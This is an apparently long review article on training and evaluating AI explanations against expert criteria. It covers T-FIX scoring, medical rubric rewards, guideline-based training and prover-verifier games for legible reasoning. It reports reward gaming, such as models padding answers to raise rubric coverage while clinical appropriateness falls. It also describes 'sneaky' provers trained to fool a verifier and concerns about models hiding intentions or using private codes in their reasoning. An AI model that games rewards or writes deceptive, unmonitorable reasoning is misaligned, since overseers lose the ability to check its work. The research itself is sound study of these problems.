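T-FIX averages only over the claims that an explanation makes and doesn't penalize omissions, so deleting any claim that scores below the average raises the score. An explanation that gave only the patient's age would score 1, even though it left out the breathing rate. FIX avoids this weakness by averaging over every pixel, so an explanation loses points for the regions it leaves out.

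The claim about drifting breaths also counts as zero in the final average, the same as an invented symptom, even though Step 2 distinguishes the two. Reporting true but unlisted claims separately would give specialists observations to investigate.

These problems matter more if developers use the score as a training target. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that future work could tune models to write explanations that align strongly with expert criteria. If the reward were the T-FIX score, leaving out the breathing pattern would increase a model's reward even when the pattern had decided its prediction. Adding a reward for accurate predictions would not prevent this, because deleting a sentence from the explanation doesn't change the prediction. Jin and colleagues barred methods tested on FIX from training on its score, partly because the experts' formulas are "by no means comprehensive".

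### The effect of explanation format on accuracy

All four T-FIX prompts asked for an explanation, so the benchmark can't show whether having to explain makes a model less accurate. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models that classified pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each model saw one or five labelled examples per class and chose among two to four classes. The researchers asked for the label alone or with one of four increasingly formal explanations: ordinary sentences, a list of visible features, if-then rules, and axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes by their properties.

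Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% for the label alone to 90.1% with axioms, and most of the drop came from one small model.

| Model | Label alone | With logic axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1% | 83.0% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 88.5% | 88.9% |

Without Qwen, average accuracy drops by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. Qwen's axioms also scored close to the minimum for mentioning what was in the picture, probably because the model had difficulty with the notation. LLaMA's accuracy on textures rose from 76.4% to 86.1% with axioms. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unfamiliar format can be too difficult for a weak model than that explanations generally reduce accuracy.

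Legal and military writers often state the conclusion first and then defend it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, found that this format made four open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters more accurate on yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. The models were right 83.9% of the time in this format, 80.9% when they gave only an answer, and 78.6% when they reasoned step by step before answering.

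The cause of this gain is unclear. A model writes from left to right, so its justification can't influence a conclusion it has already stated, although the format did let it restate the conclusion at the end. Qian and colleagues also removed the instructions about presenting the conclusion clearly, and accuracy fell to 51.0%. On the financial questions it fell to 35.1%, although the same models were right 94.3% of the time when they answered directly. Since the models could answer most of these questions, the scoring software probably failed to find many of their answers in the text. If so, part of the format's advantage may be that it makes answers easier to find.

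Both experiments changed the form of the explanation but didn't require particular expert criteria, so they don't measure what a model would lose if it could use only the criteria on a sepsis list.

### What experts say and how they judge

Even a carefully written list of criteria may not describe how the experts who wrote it judge. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness, and later described their criteria. The researchers then edited a small language model to imitate each expert, using a few of that expert's scores and different amounts of background.

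When the edit included only the expert's professional background, the model gave the same score as the expert 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The average fell by about three percentage points. Also adding the experts' explanations of particular scores brought the total fall to about five points.

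Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they could not put into words, or that their stated criteria were later rationalizations. The editing method may also have handled longer descriptions badly, since the study used only one method and one model.

The experts' own scores were unstable too. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been very small. But no fixed list could reproduce scores that change in this way, and a system that failed to reproduce them might still judge well, just as Goldberg's formulas outperformed most of the psychologists they imitated.

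Much larger evidence comes from Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had judged them, such as whether reviewers accepted a paper or readers voted for a story. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model that saw only scores on explicit criteria with a full model that also learned from the texts themselves. They measured the share of the predictable judgment that the criteria captured:

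share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 from a model's AUC leaves its improvement over guessing. For votes on short stories, the AUC was 0.665 with the criteria and 0.792 for the full model, so the criteria captured 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or 57%, of the full model's improvement. For the acceptance of academic papers, they captured 61%. When the two models preferred different papers, the reviewers' actual choice matched the full model's about twice as often as it matched the criteria model's. Explicit criteria did better in programming and mathematics, but still missed up to 28% of the improvement on some programming tasks and up to 26% on some mathematics tasks.

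Algorithms rather than experts found these criteria in the data, language models refined the wording, and the researchers estimated how much any undiscovered criteria could add. A list that experts wrote from memory would probably capture less. Spangher and colleagues also removed many misleading clues, such as a text's topic or the time of posting, and the gap remained. They do not call the gap tacit knowledge, because they ruled out other explanations without directly establishing this one. Their data also record people's preferences, which can follow fashion, whereas anything missing from a sepsis list would have to be validated against patient outcomes.

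Spangher and colleagues also varied how much weight a model gave to the explicit criteria. As that weight increased, the model lost more of the unstated part of people's preferences, but emphasizing the unstated part did not cause a matching loss of the explicit part. A model trained to emphasize explicit criteria could become worse at making the judgment as well as explaining it.

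## Training language models on guidelines and expert checklists

Expert rules can also make a language model more capable, for example when developers use them to generate practice questions with known answers. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with 841 clinical guidelines, most of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and its average accuracy on four tests of medical reasoning rose from 53.3% to 58.9%.

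### From guidelines to practice questions

GPT-5.4 extracted recommendations that link a condition to an action and rewrote each one as a decision tree. Software then converted the trees into 2,793 short programs that each take a patient's details and return the recommended action. For example, a made-up rule might recommend hospital for a pneumonia patient whose blood oxygen is below 90%, or who is over 65 and confused, and treatment at home otherwise.

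A factual question gives every detail, such as a confused 70-year-old with 95% oxygen. The program's output, "hospital", is the correct answer, and GPT-5.4 writes out the steps that led to it. A counterfactual question hides one detail and changes another. For example, it might say that the rule recommended hospital for a 70-year-old with 95% oxygen, and ask what the rule would recommend if the patient were 50. The model has to infer that the patient was confused, since the rule would otherwise have recommended home. It then changes the age, keeps the confusion and gets "home".

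Qwen first learned to imitate written solutions to an equal mix of both types. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer to a factual question earned a reward of 1 if its final action matched the program's and 0 if it didn't. The content of the reasoning didn't affect this reward.

The same guidelines helped much less, or did harm, when Shen and colleagues used them in other ways.

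| Use of the guidelines | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3 |
| Further training on the guideline text | 48.5 |
| Relevant passages added to each question | 54.1 |
| Three worked examples added to each question | 54.1 |
| Practice questions (MedGuideX) | 58.9 |
| Practice questions, plus a reward for reasoning consistent with the guideline | 56.2 |

Of these comparisons, the one in the last row comes closest to measuring the capability lost by rewarding expert alignment. Both versions started from the same partly trained model and received the same reward for correct actions, but a judge model also rewarded one version for reasoning consistent with a guideline. With this added reward, accuracy fell on all four tests. One possible reason is that the two rewards were added together, so a wrong action could still receive some reward if the reasoning sounded right. The judge may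 also have compared some answers with the wrong guideline, because software sometimes selected the guideline by matching words.

Running the programs to get answers also raised accuracy more than having GPT-5.4 answer the same practice questions by reading the guideline. In a matched comparison, accuracy rose by 8.7 points on published case reports and 6.9 on exam questions with the programs' answers, and by 6.5 and 5.6 points with GPT-5.4's. The programs were not always right, however. Shen and colleagues found that the program for a rule about collecting urine from children could recommend two methods at once, although the guideline allowed the second only if the first was unavailable.

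The trained model corrected 325 of the original model's wrong answers across the four tests, but it got 93 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, including 55 on the 897 case reports. The counts don't show whether a guideline led to the wrong answers or the training disrupted the model's existing knowledge. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss the patients for whom the training made the answer worse.

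Shen and colleagues also gave the models 300 short cases, along with guideline passages held out of training. The trained model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases and the original in 58.7%. But two judge models rated the trained model's written reasoning as both applying the rule correctly and leading to the right action in only 59% to 60% of cases. In another 8% or 9% of cases, it chose the right action without adequate support from the guideline.

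### Applying a score and forecasting it

Some guidelines are exact enough for software to check every step. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025) used three of these at Heidelberg University in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*. SOFA scores how badly each of six organ systems is failing, from 0 to 4 points. Sepsis-3 defines sepsis as a suspected infection with a rise of at least two points in the total SOFA score. SAPS-II converts measurements, age and chronic illness into a probability of dying in hospital.

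The researchers used templates to write out the calculations for real intensive care patients and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15,000 examples. They tested whether each line of its answers followed from the line before. The final step to the SOFA total was correct every time, compared with 89% for a Llama model almost nine times as large that had not been trained on the task. For the SAPS-II total, the figures were 100% and 32%. The trained model also learned exceptions, such as changes to an organ's score for patients with certain chronic diseases. The larger model had the rules in its prompt but only one worked example, so the comparison mainly shows the value of training on the task.

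The trained model got the current SOFA total right for 97.9% of patients, but the next day's total for only 20.3%. Adding a separate forecasting model raised next-day accuracy to 24.3%. The combined system flagged 38.6% of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition the next day, and by calculation only about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

The written rules don't seem to have caused this weakness. The combined system had an F1 of 0.309, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The system scored 0.277 when it predicted sepsis without writing out the rules, and XGBoost scored between 0.300 and 0.332. Staniek and colleagues conclude that predicting a full day ahead is the main difficulty.

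Most of the alarms were false, even though the step from the forecast scores to the sepsis label was correct in every case. In the false alarms, the rules were applied correctly to measurements that never occurred, so a physician who checked the explanation against the guideline could easily miss the problem.

### Leaving the rules to software

If applying a guideline is mechanical, ordinary software can do it. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system for planning cancer treatment. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. A rule engine, a program that applies written rules exactly, then works out the stage of the cancer and selects the matching part of the guideline. The language model writes the treatment plan from that part.

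For lung cancer, the researchers gave the rule engine and a language model the same facts. The engine chose the same treatment category as the patient's clinicians in 79.9% of cases. The model did so in 59.5% of cases with the guideline's rules in its prompt, 58.3% when it also reasoned step by step, and 35.4% when nine worked examples were added. Most of the difference came from cancers that had spread. The language models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might apply the rules better.

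The engine still depended on the model to read the record correctly. When it received a free-text summary and the model's predicted stage instead of the list of facts, its agreement with the clinicians fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. The full system identified the exact stage in only 26.9% of the English-language cases.

A rule engine solves part of the faithfulness problem, because the rules it reports are the ones it used to select the treatment category. A physician can rerun those rules, and then only needs to check the list of facts against the record and the written plan against the guideline.

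*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a rule engine designed for patient records that leave facts out, as real ones often do. It marks each condition in a rule as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. In the paper's invented example, a man with chest tightness has a normal blood test for heart damage, but also a sore calf after a 13-hour flight. The normal test doesn't contradict a rule about blood clots in the lungs, so that rule stays active. Language models for different specialties then judge whether the matched guidelines suit the patient, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer, with no check that it follows the rules.

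VerClin scored 50.4 out of 100 on the hardest part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. GPT-5.2 scored 45.7 when given the five most relevant guidelines as text and 37.6 without them. But Fan and colleagues took the guidelines from HealthBench's own scoring criteria (leaving out the test questions) and corrected VerClin using its failures on the benchmarks they were testing it on. On a second set of conversations, removing these corrections lowered its score from 74.2 to 69.5, about the same as the 69.9 for guidelines supplied as text. VerClin's advantage may therefore be much smaller on questions it hasn't been tuned for.

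### Rubrics as rewards

Many medical questions have no single correct answer that a program can check. A parent who asks about a baby's fever, for example, needs a clearly worded reply with the right level of urgency, and perhaps a question in return. Developers often use rubrics to train models for such tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational assessment and describes how developers used rubrics first to evaluate language models and later to train them.

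In the usual method, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_m s_m) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores them all. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek-R1's training used the same step with rewards for correct final answers.

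Suppose correct triage, such as telling a patient to go to the emergency department now, is worth 5 points, and five minor reminders are worth 2 points each, for a maximum of 15. An answer with all the reminders but no triage scores 10/15, or 0.67, while one with only the triage scores 5/15, or 0.33. If the model writes six answers of the first type and two of the second, the average is 0.58. Training then makes the reminders more likely and correct triage less likely. An answer with both would score 1, but the model can't learn from such an answer until it happens to write one.

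### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a real model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics that usually contained about 30 criteria each, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

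Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,890-character answer that met neither of the clinicians' two criteria for the case.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, but bias in its scoring probably doesn't explain the fall. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' almost as well as physicians' verdicts agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect). A judge model from another company also scored the trained model much lower on appropriateness than the original. When the two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, they chose the original model's answer 66% and 94% of the time, excluding ties.

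The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, risky test did not lower it.

They also tested several other explanations for the fall:

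- **Length.** Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.
- **Weights.** Tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing duplicates and penalizing needless tests left it at 25.3. A larger reward for triage may not help if the model seldom gets triage right, whereas it can add reminders almost at will.
- **Drift.** A strong penalty for departing from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.
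- **Data.** Training a model to imitate answers that had scored best on this kind of rubric raised appropriateness to 66.3. Using a rubric to choose among finished answers therefore did not cause the damage.

The effect also depended on the task. Similar training lowered appropriateness by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing.

### Criteria that must hold together

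*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into a few groups and giving points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the triage example, one group, worth 9 points, could contain the triage criterion and two related reminders, such as which symptoms to watch for on the way. The other three reminders would form a second group worth 6 points.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
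|---|---|---|
| All five reminders, no triage | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Triage only | 0.33 | 0 |
| Triage and its two related reminders | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 |

Under the weighted sum, the answer that omits triage scores higher than the short, useful one in the third row. Grouping reverses this order, but an answer with only the triage now scores zero, even though it might be the best reply in an emergency. The answer without triage still scores 0.40.

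Grouping also changes which improvements pay best. Let p_i be the chance that the model meets criterion i, W the total weight and W_k the weight of the criterion's group. For a small increase in p_i, the expected reward rises at the rate

- w_i ÷ W under the weighted sum
- (W_k ÷ W) × (the chance of meeting all the group's other criteria) with grouping, if the criteria are independent.

Suppose the model gives each reminder 90% of the time but correct triage only 10% of the time. Under the weighted sum, improving triage raises the reward 2.5 times as much as improving a reminder by the same amount. With grouping, it raises the reward nine times as much as improving a reminder in the same group, because those reminders add little to the reward until the triage is right.

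The researchers tested grouping the criteria without rewording them. They also tested ProRubric, a fuller method in which a language model rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
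| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. Both also improved coverage. But the model trained with ProRubric still scored well below the original on appropriateness, and its answers were about three times as long. Points still add up across groups, so adding material still raises the score. The judge did as well when it read the whole list and gave one overall score, so the strict all-or-nothing rule was not essential.

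These results support the paper's argument that the weighted sum is a major cause of the problem, but its claim that the medical criteria "are not to blame" is too strong. According to the paper, Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier seen a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. The table gives some support to that view, because adding one criterion, for staying on topic and suiting the person, recovered 8.2 points without any grouping, nearly as much as grouping did. Part of that gain is expected, since the new criterion is nearly the same as the clinicians' test, but it still shows that the original list left out something the clinicians cared about.

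### Answers better than the criteria

Developers can reduce both problems by combining the criteria differently or by adding what experts notice is missing. Neither change helps when an answer is better than the experts' judgment, because the experts don't know what to add. Suppose two answers meet the same criteria, but one also bases its correct sepsis warning on a drift in the time between the patient's breaths. Any formula that uses only the verdicts on those criteria gives both answers the same reward. If the rubric penalizes signs that the guidelines don't support, the more informative answer scores lower, as it does under T-FIX.

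A judge that gives one overall score could in principle reward the better answer. But it would have to recognize that the breathing pattern is a real warning sign, which is not in the rubric or in current medical knowledge.

Benchmarks that use physicians' answers as the standard can't reveal this limit. Clinicians could recognize bad answers, so the appropriateness test was able to show that a weighted sum can reward them. But if a model makes a correct diagnosis that the physicians missed, the same kind of test counts it as an error. The gain from MedGuideX therefore shows closer agreement with exam keys and recorded diagnoses, some of which may be wrong. Lu and colleagues likewise measured agreement with the treatment categories in clinicians' plans.

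The Heidelberg study used later measurements from real patients, but even its definition of sepsis depends partly on what doctors did. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. A model's correct warning about an infection that the doctors overlooked would therefore count as a false alarm. To find out whether a model detects something that experts miss, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the experts' judgment, such as whether the patient survived.

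## Solving first and explaining afterwards

The MedGuideX model became less accurate when its reward also depended on how well its reasoning followed a guideline. A developer can try to avoid this kind of loss by letting a model solve each problem with any method that works, then adding a readable explanation afterwards. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on school mathematics, where every problem has a known answer and a reader can check a solution line by line.

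### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times in one answer, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

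A solution is *legible*, in their sense, if readers accept it when it is right and similar-looking wrong solutions don't fool them. To train for this, they used a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier learns from solutions that the researchers know to be right or wrong, including deceptive ones from earlier rounds.
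2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The prover's training stops when its wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as its right ones do.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models return to their starting state.

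Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The game worked when training the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth as much as the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped getting harder to fool.

A solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the average score of several solutions to the same problem. The table shows the rewards four invented solutions would get in each role.

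| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong and convincing | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier gets no more reward than a wrong one, so training discourages correct methods that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

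### The legibility tax

By the last round, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the prover's accuracy as 60% and the other model's as 80%. This loss of about 20 percentage points is the *legibility tax*.

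The figure may overstate how much capability a model must lose to give a readable explanation. The prover's text was both its working and its explanation, so making the text easy to check also restricted how the prover could reach the answer. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, which may be why the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the first problem by letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof. They also worried that training a model to make its reasoning readable could make it more likely to hide its intentions.

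### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to give correct answers, then left it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working as a step-by-step solution. The translator takes the prover's place in the game. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The solver and the translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from 2023, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

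| System | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation changed the result by about one problem, which is not very impressive because the translator was given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. There is less evidence that translation made the solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. The translator also writes up the 43% of answers that are wrong, so somebody still has to catch those.

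The 22.3% for the ordinary game is a weak basis for measuring the tax. Kim and Lee's version differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and reward scaling. It also showed the sneaky prover the correct answers, and it stopped after four rounds. The prover had to write its proof without first working out the problem separately, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of the tax.

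### What the translation preserves

Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of their test translations met this standard. The usual definition of faithfulness is stricter and requires the explanation to describe what produced the answer. Kim and Lee instructed the translator to give the same reasoning as the solver, but neither the reward nor the test checked whether it did.

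In one of their examples, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the translator included the addition. After eight rounds, it worked out 42 and 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. A reader can tell which answer is right only by supplying the missing step. That is easy here, but the training evidently did not stop the translator from leaving out the decisive step.

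### Proofs and forecasts

A translation that differs from the solver's reasoning does no harm if it proves the answer. Suppose a model uses a pattern that nobody understands to answer that 221 is not prime. If the translation is "221 = 13 × 17", a reader can multiply the two numbers and be certain of the answer without knowing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned.

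A sepsis forecast is different because no list of true facts about the patient proves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients have a fever and a positive SIRS result, and 20 of them develop sepsis. The solver uses the drift in the spacing of breaths to pick out 10 of the 100, and 8 of these 10 develop sepsis. The translator then cites the fever and the SIRS result to explain each warning. The explanation is true, agrees with the guideline, and gives the same answer as the solver. But it fits all 100 patients equally well, so it supports a risk of 20% rather than 80%.

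Suppose the hospital replaces its monitors and the breathing signal becomes meaningless. The solver might pick 10 of the 100 patients more or less at random, and only about 2 of them would develop sepsis. The explanations would stay the same, so a physician who checked them against the charts would have no sign that the system had failed.

The formal conditions of the game can't hold for such forecasts either. They require the verifier to reject every wrong answer, but a forecast can turn out wrong even when every fact in its explanation is true and relevant. To judge the forecast, the physician needs the system's record of past results or the solver's own working. Whether the working is readable depends largely on how developers train the solver.

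### DeepSeek-R1 and free reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with almost no constraint on its reasoning. It gave the model no worked examples from people and rewarded only correct answers and a required layout. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) justifies this with the hypothesis that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

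The rise shows that a model can learn to reason well without human examples, but not that human examples would have held it back. Testing that would have required a second model that differed only in having such examples. DeepSeek's later model, R1, started from thousands of readable examples and scored 79.8% on the same competition. R1 also had other additional training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, but it does show that a model trained towards readable reasoning can match R1-Zero's score.

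R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, so reasoning with 180 English words out of 200 would earn 0.9 on an English question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, reports a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. Adding it kept the language consistent and left accuracy in mathematics about the same, but slightly lowered accuracy in programming.

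This is direct evidence that a rule about readability can reduce capability a little. But a model can write entirely in English and still use any strategy it has learned. A rule that reasoning must rest on the SIRS criteria would exclude whole strategies, and we can't tell from the language test how much that would reduce capability.

DeepSeek also used translation, but to make training examples. It collected R1-Zero's reasoning and kept only cases with a correct answer and a readable format. People rewrote some of these in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 then learned from these examples, so it reasons in the readable style from the start instead of having its working translated afterwards. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero. DeepSeek warns that such humanlike patterns may lead users to trust the model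 more than they should.

### Whether readability must reduce performance

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that limiting how far a model's text departs from human language also limits the reward the model can reach. They call this departure *language drift* and measure it across the reasoning and answer together, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

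A small example shows why the theorem holds and how little it implies about the size of the cost. Suppose that in human writing on some question, the same reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and to one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model copies the reasoning exactly but gives the right answer with probability q. Its drift is then

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ q) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ (1 − q))

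The drift is 0 when q is 0.9, 0.14 when q is 0.99 and 0.37 when q is 0.999, and it grows without bound as q approaches 1. Any limit on drift therefore rules out perfect accuracy, but a limit of 0.14 would still allow 99%. The model's reasoning text doesn't change in this example, but Sullivan and Koller still count it as drift because the same words now lead to different answers.

They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is in practice, and their experiments suggest that this depends on the task. When a model had to learn something it could not already do, rewarding correct answers caused more drift than training on worked examples. Models from separate training runs also came to use language differently, so one might be unable to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same task.

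### Readable to a strong grader, unusable to a weak one

In late 2025, the reasoning of several leading models was still highly readable by one measure. Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning on hard problems they had solved. The models scored between 97% and 99.9% for readability and between 95% and 99.4% for completeness.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They gave two small models growing portions of a larger model's correct reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The test covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. More accurate models tended to produce less usable reasoning, although the correlation was modest (−0.39).

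GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for usable reasoning. In the grading by Emmons and colleagues, it had scored 99.7% for readability and 96.7% for completeness. A strong grader can probably fill in the gaps between short steps, which a small model needs spelled out. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usable reasoning, so the two can go together. Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether the general pattern is inevitable or arises because developers don't train for usable reasoning.

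They also tested whether usable reasoning helps a small model catch mistakes. It did in mathematics, where a larger share of a small checker's alarms was justified when the model's reasoning was more usable (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90 for one checker). In graduate-level science, no such benefit remained after the researchers accounted for length. A small checker can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a scientific fact it doesn't know from the text alone. A physician faces the same difficulty with the breathing pattern, because the system can state in its reasoning that the pattern predicts sepsis but can't prove it there.

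### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers can also reward reasoning for being informative about the answer, without prescribing what it should contain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have a model write several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each with its own answer. The reward for one piece is

(ln p − ln p̄) ÷ length of the answer

Here p is the probability of the answer given its own reasoning, and p̄ is its average probability over all the pieces of reasoning. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.3 after each of three others, the average is 0.45 and the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.45), or 0.69. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because the choice of reasoning would make no difference. A separate penalty discourages changes in which answers follow from a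 given text, to keep the model from developing a private code.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to reason more briefly. The shortening had lowered its combined score for readability and completeness on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. Performance on separate tests of general knowledge and competition mathematics stayed the same or improved. Making the reasoning more readable therefore did not appear to reduce capability in this experiment, but the original loss in readability and completeness was small, and simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well.

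They also looked for passages whose inclusion in the model's reasoning changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The share of responses with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to as much as 41.9% after training, but the margins of error overlap widely. Readers may not be able to find these passages even when they exist. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the text alone reveals which steps mattered reasonably well in incorrect answers, but hardly at all in correct ones.

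Rewarding informative reasoning can have the opposite effect from rewarding expert alignment. If the drift in a patient's breathing determines the forecast, reasoning that mentions the drift can receive a higher reward because it makes the answer easier to predict, but T-FIX would score the same explanation lower.

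## Predictive signals that experts had not listed

Researchers have looked for signals that experts miss by using patients' own reports of knee pain as an outcome that doesn't depend on experts' judgment.

### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

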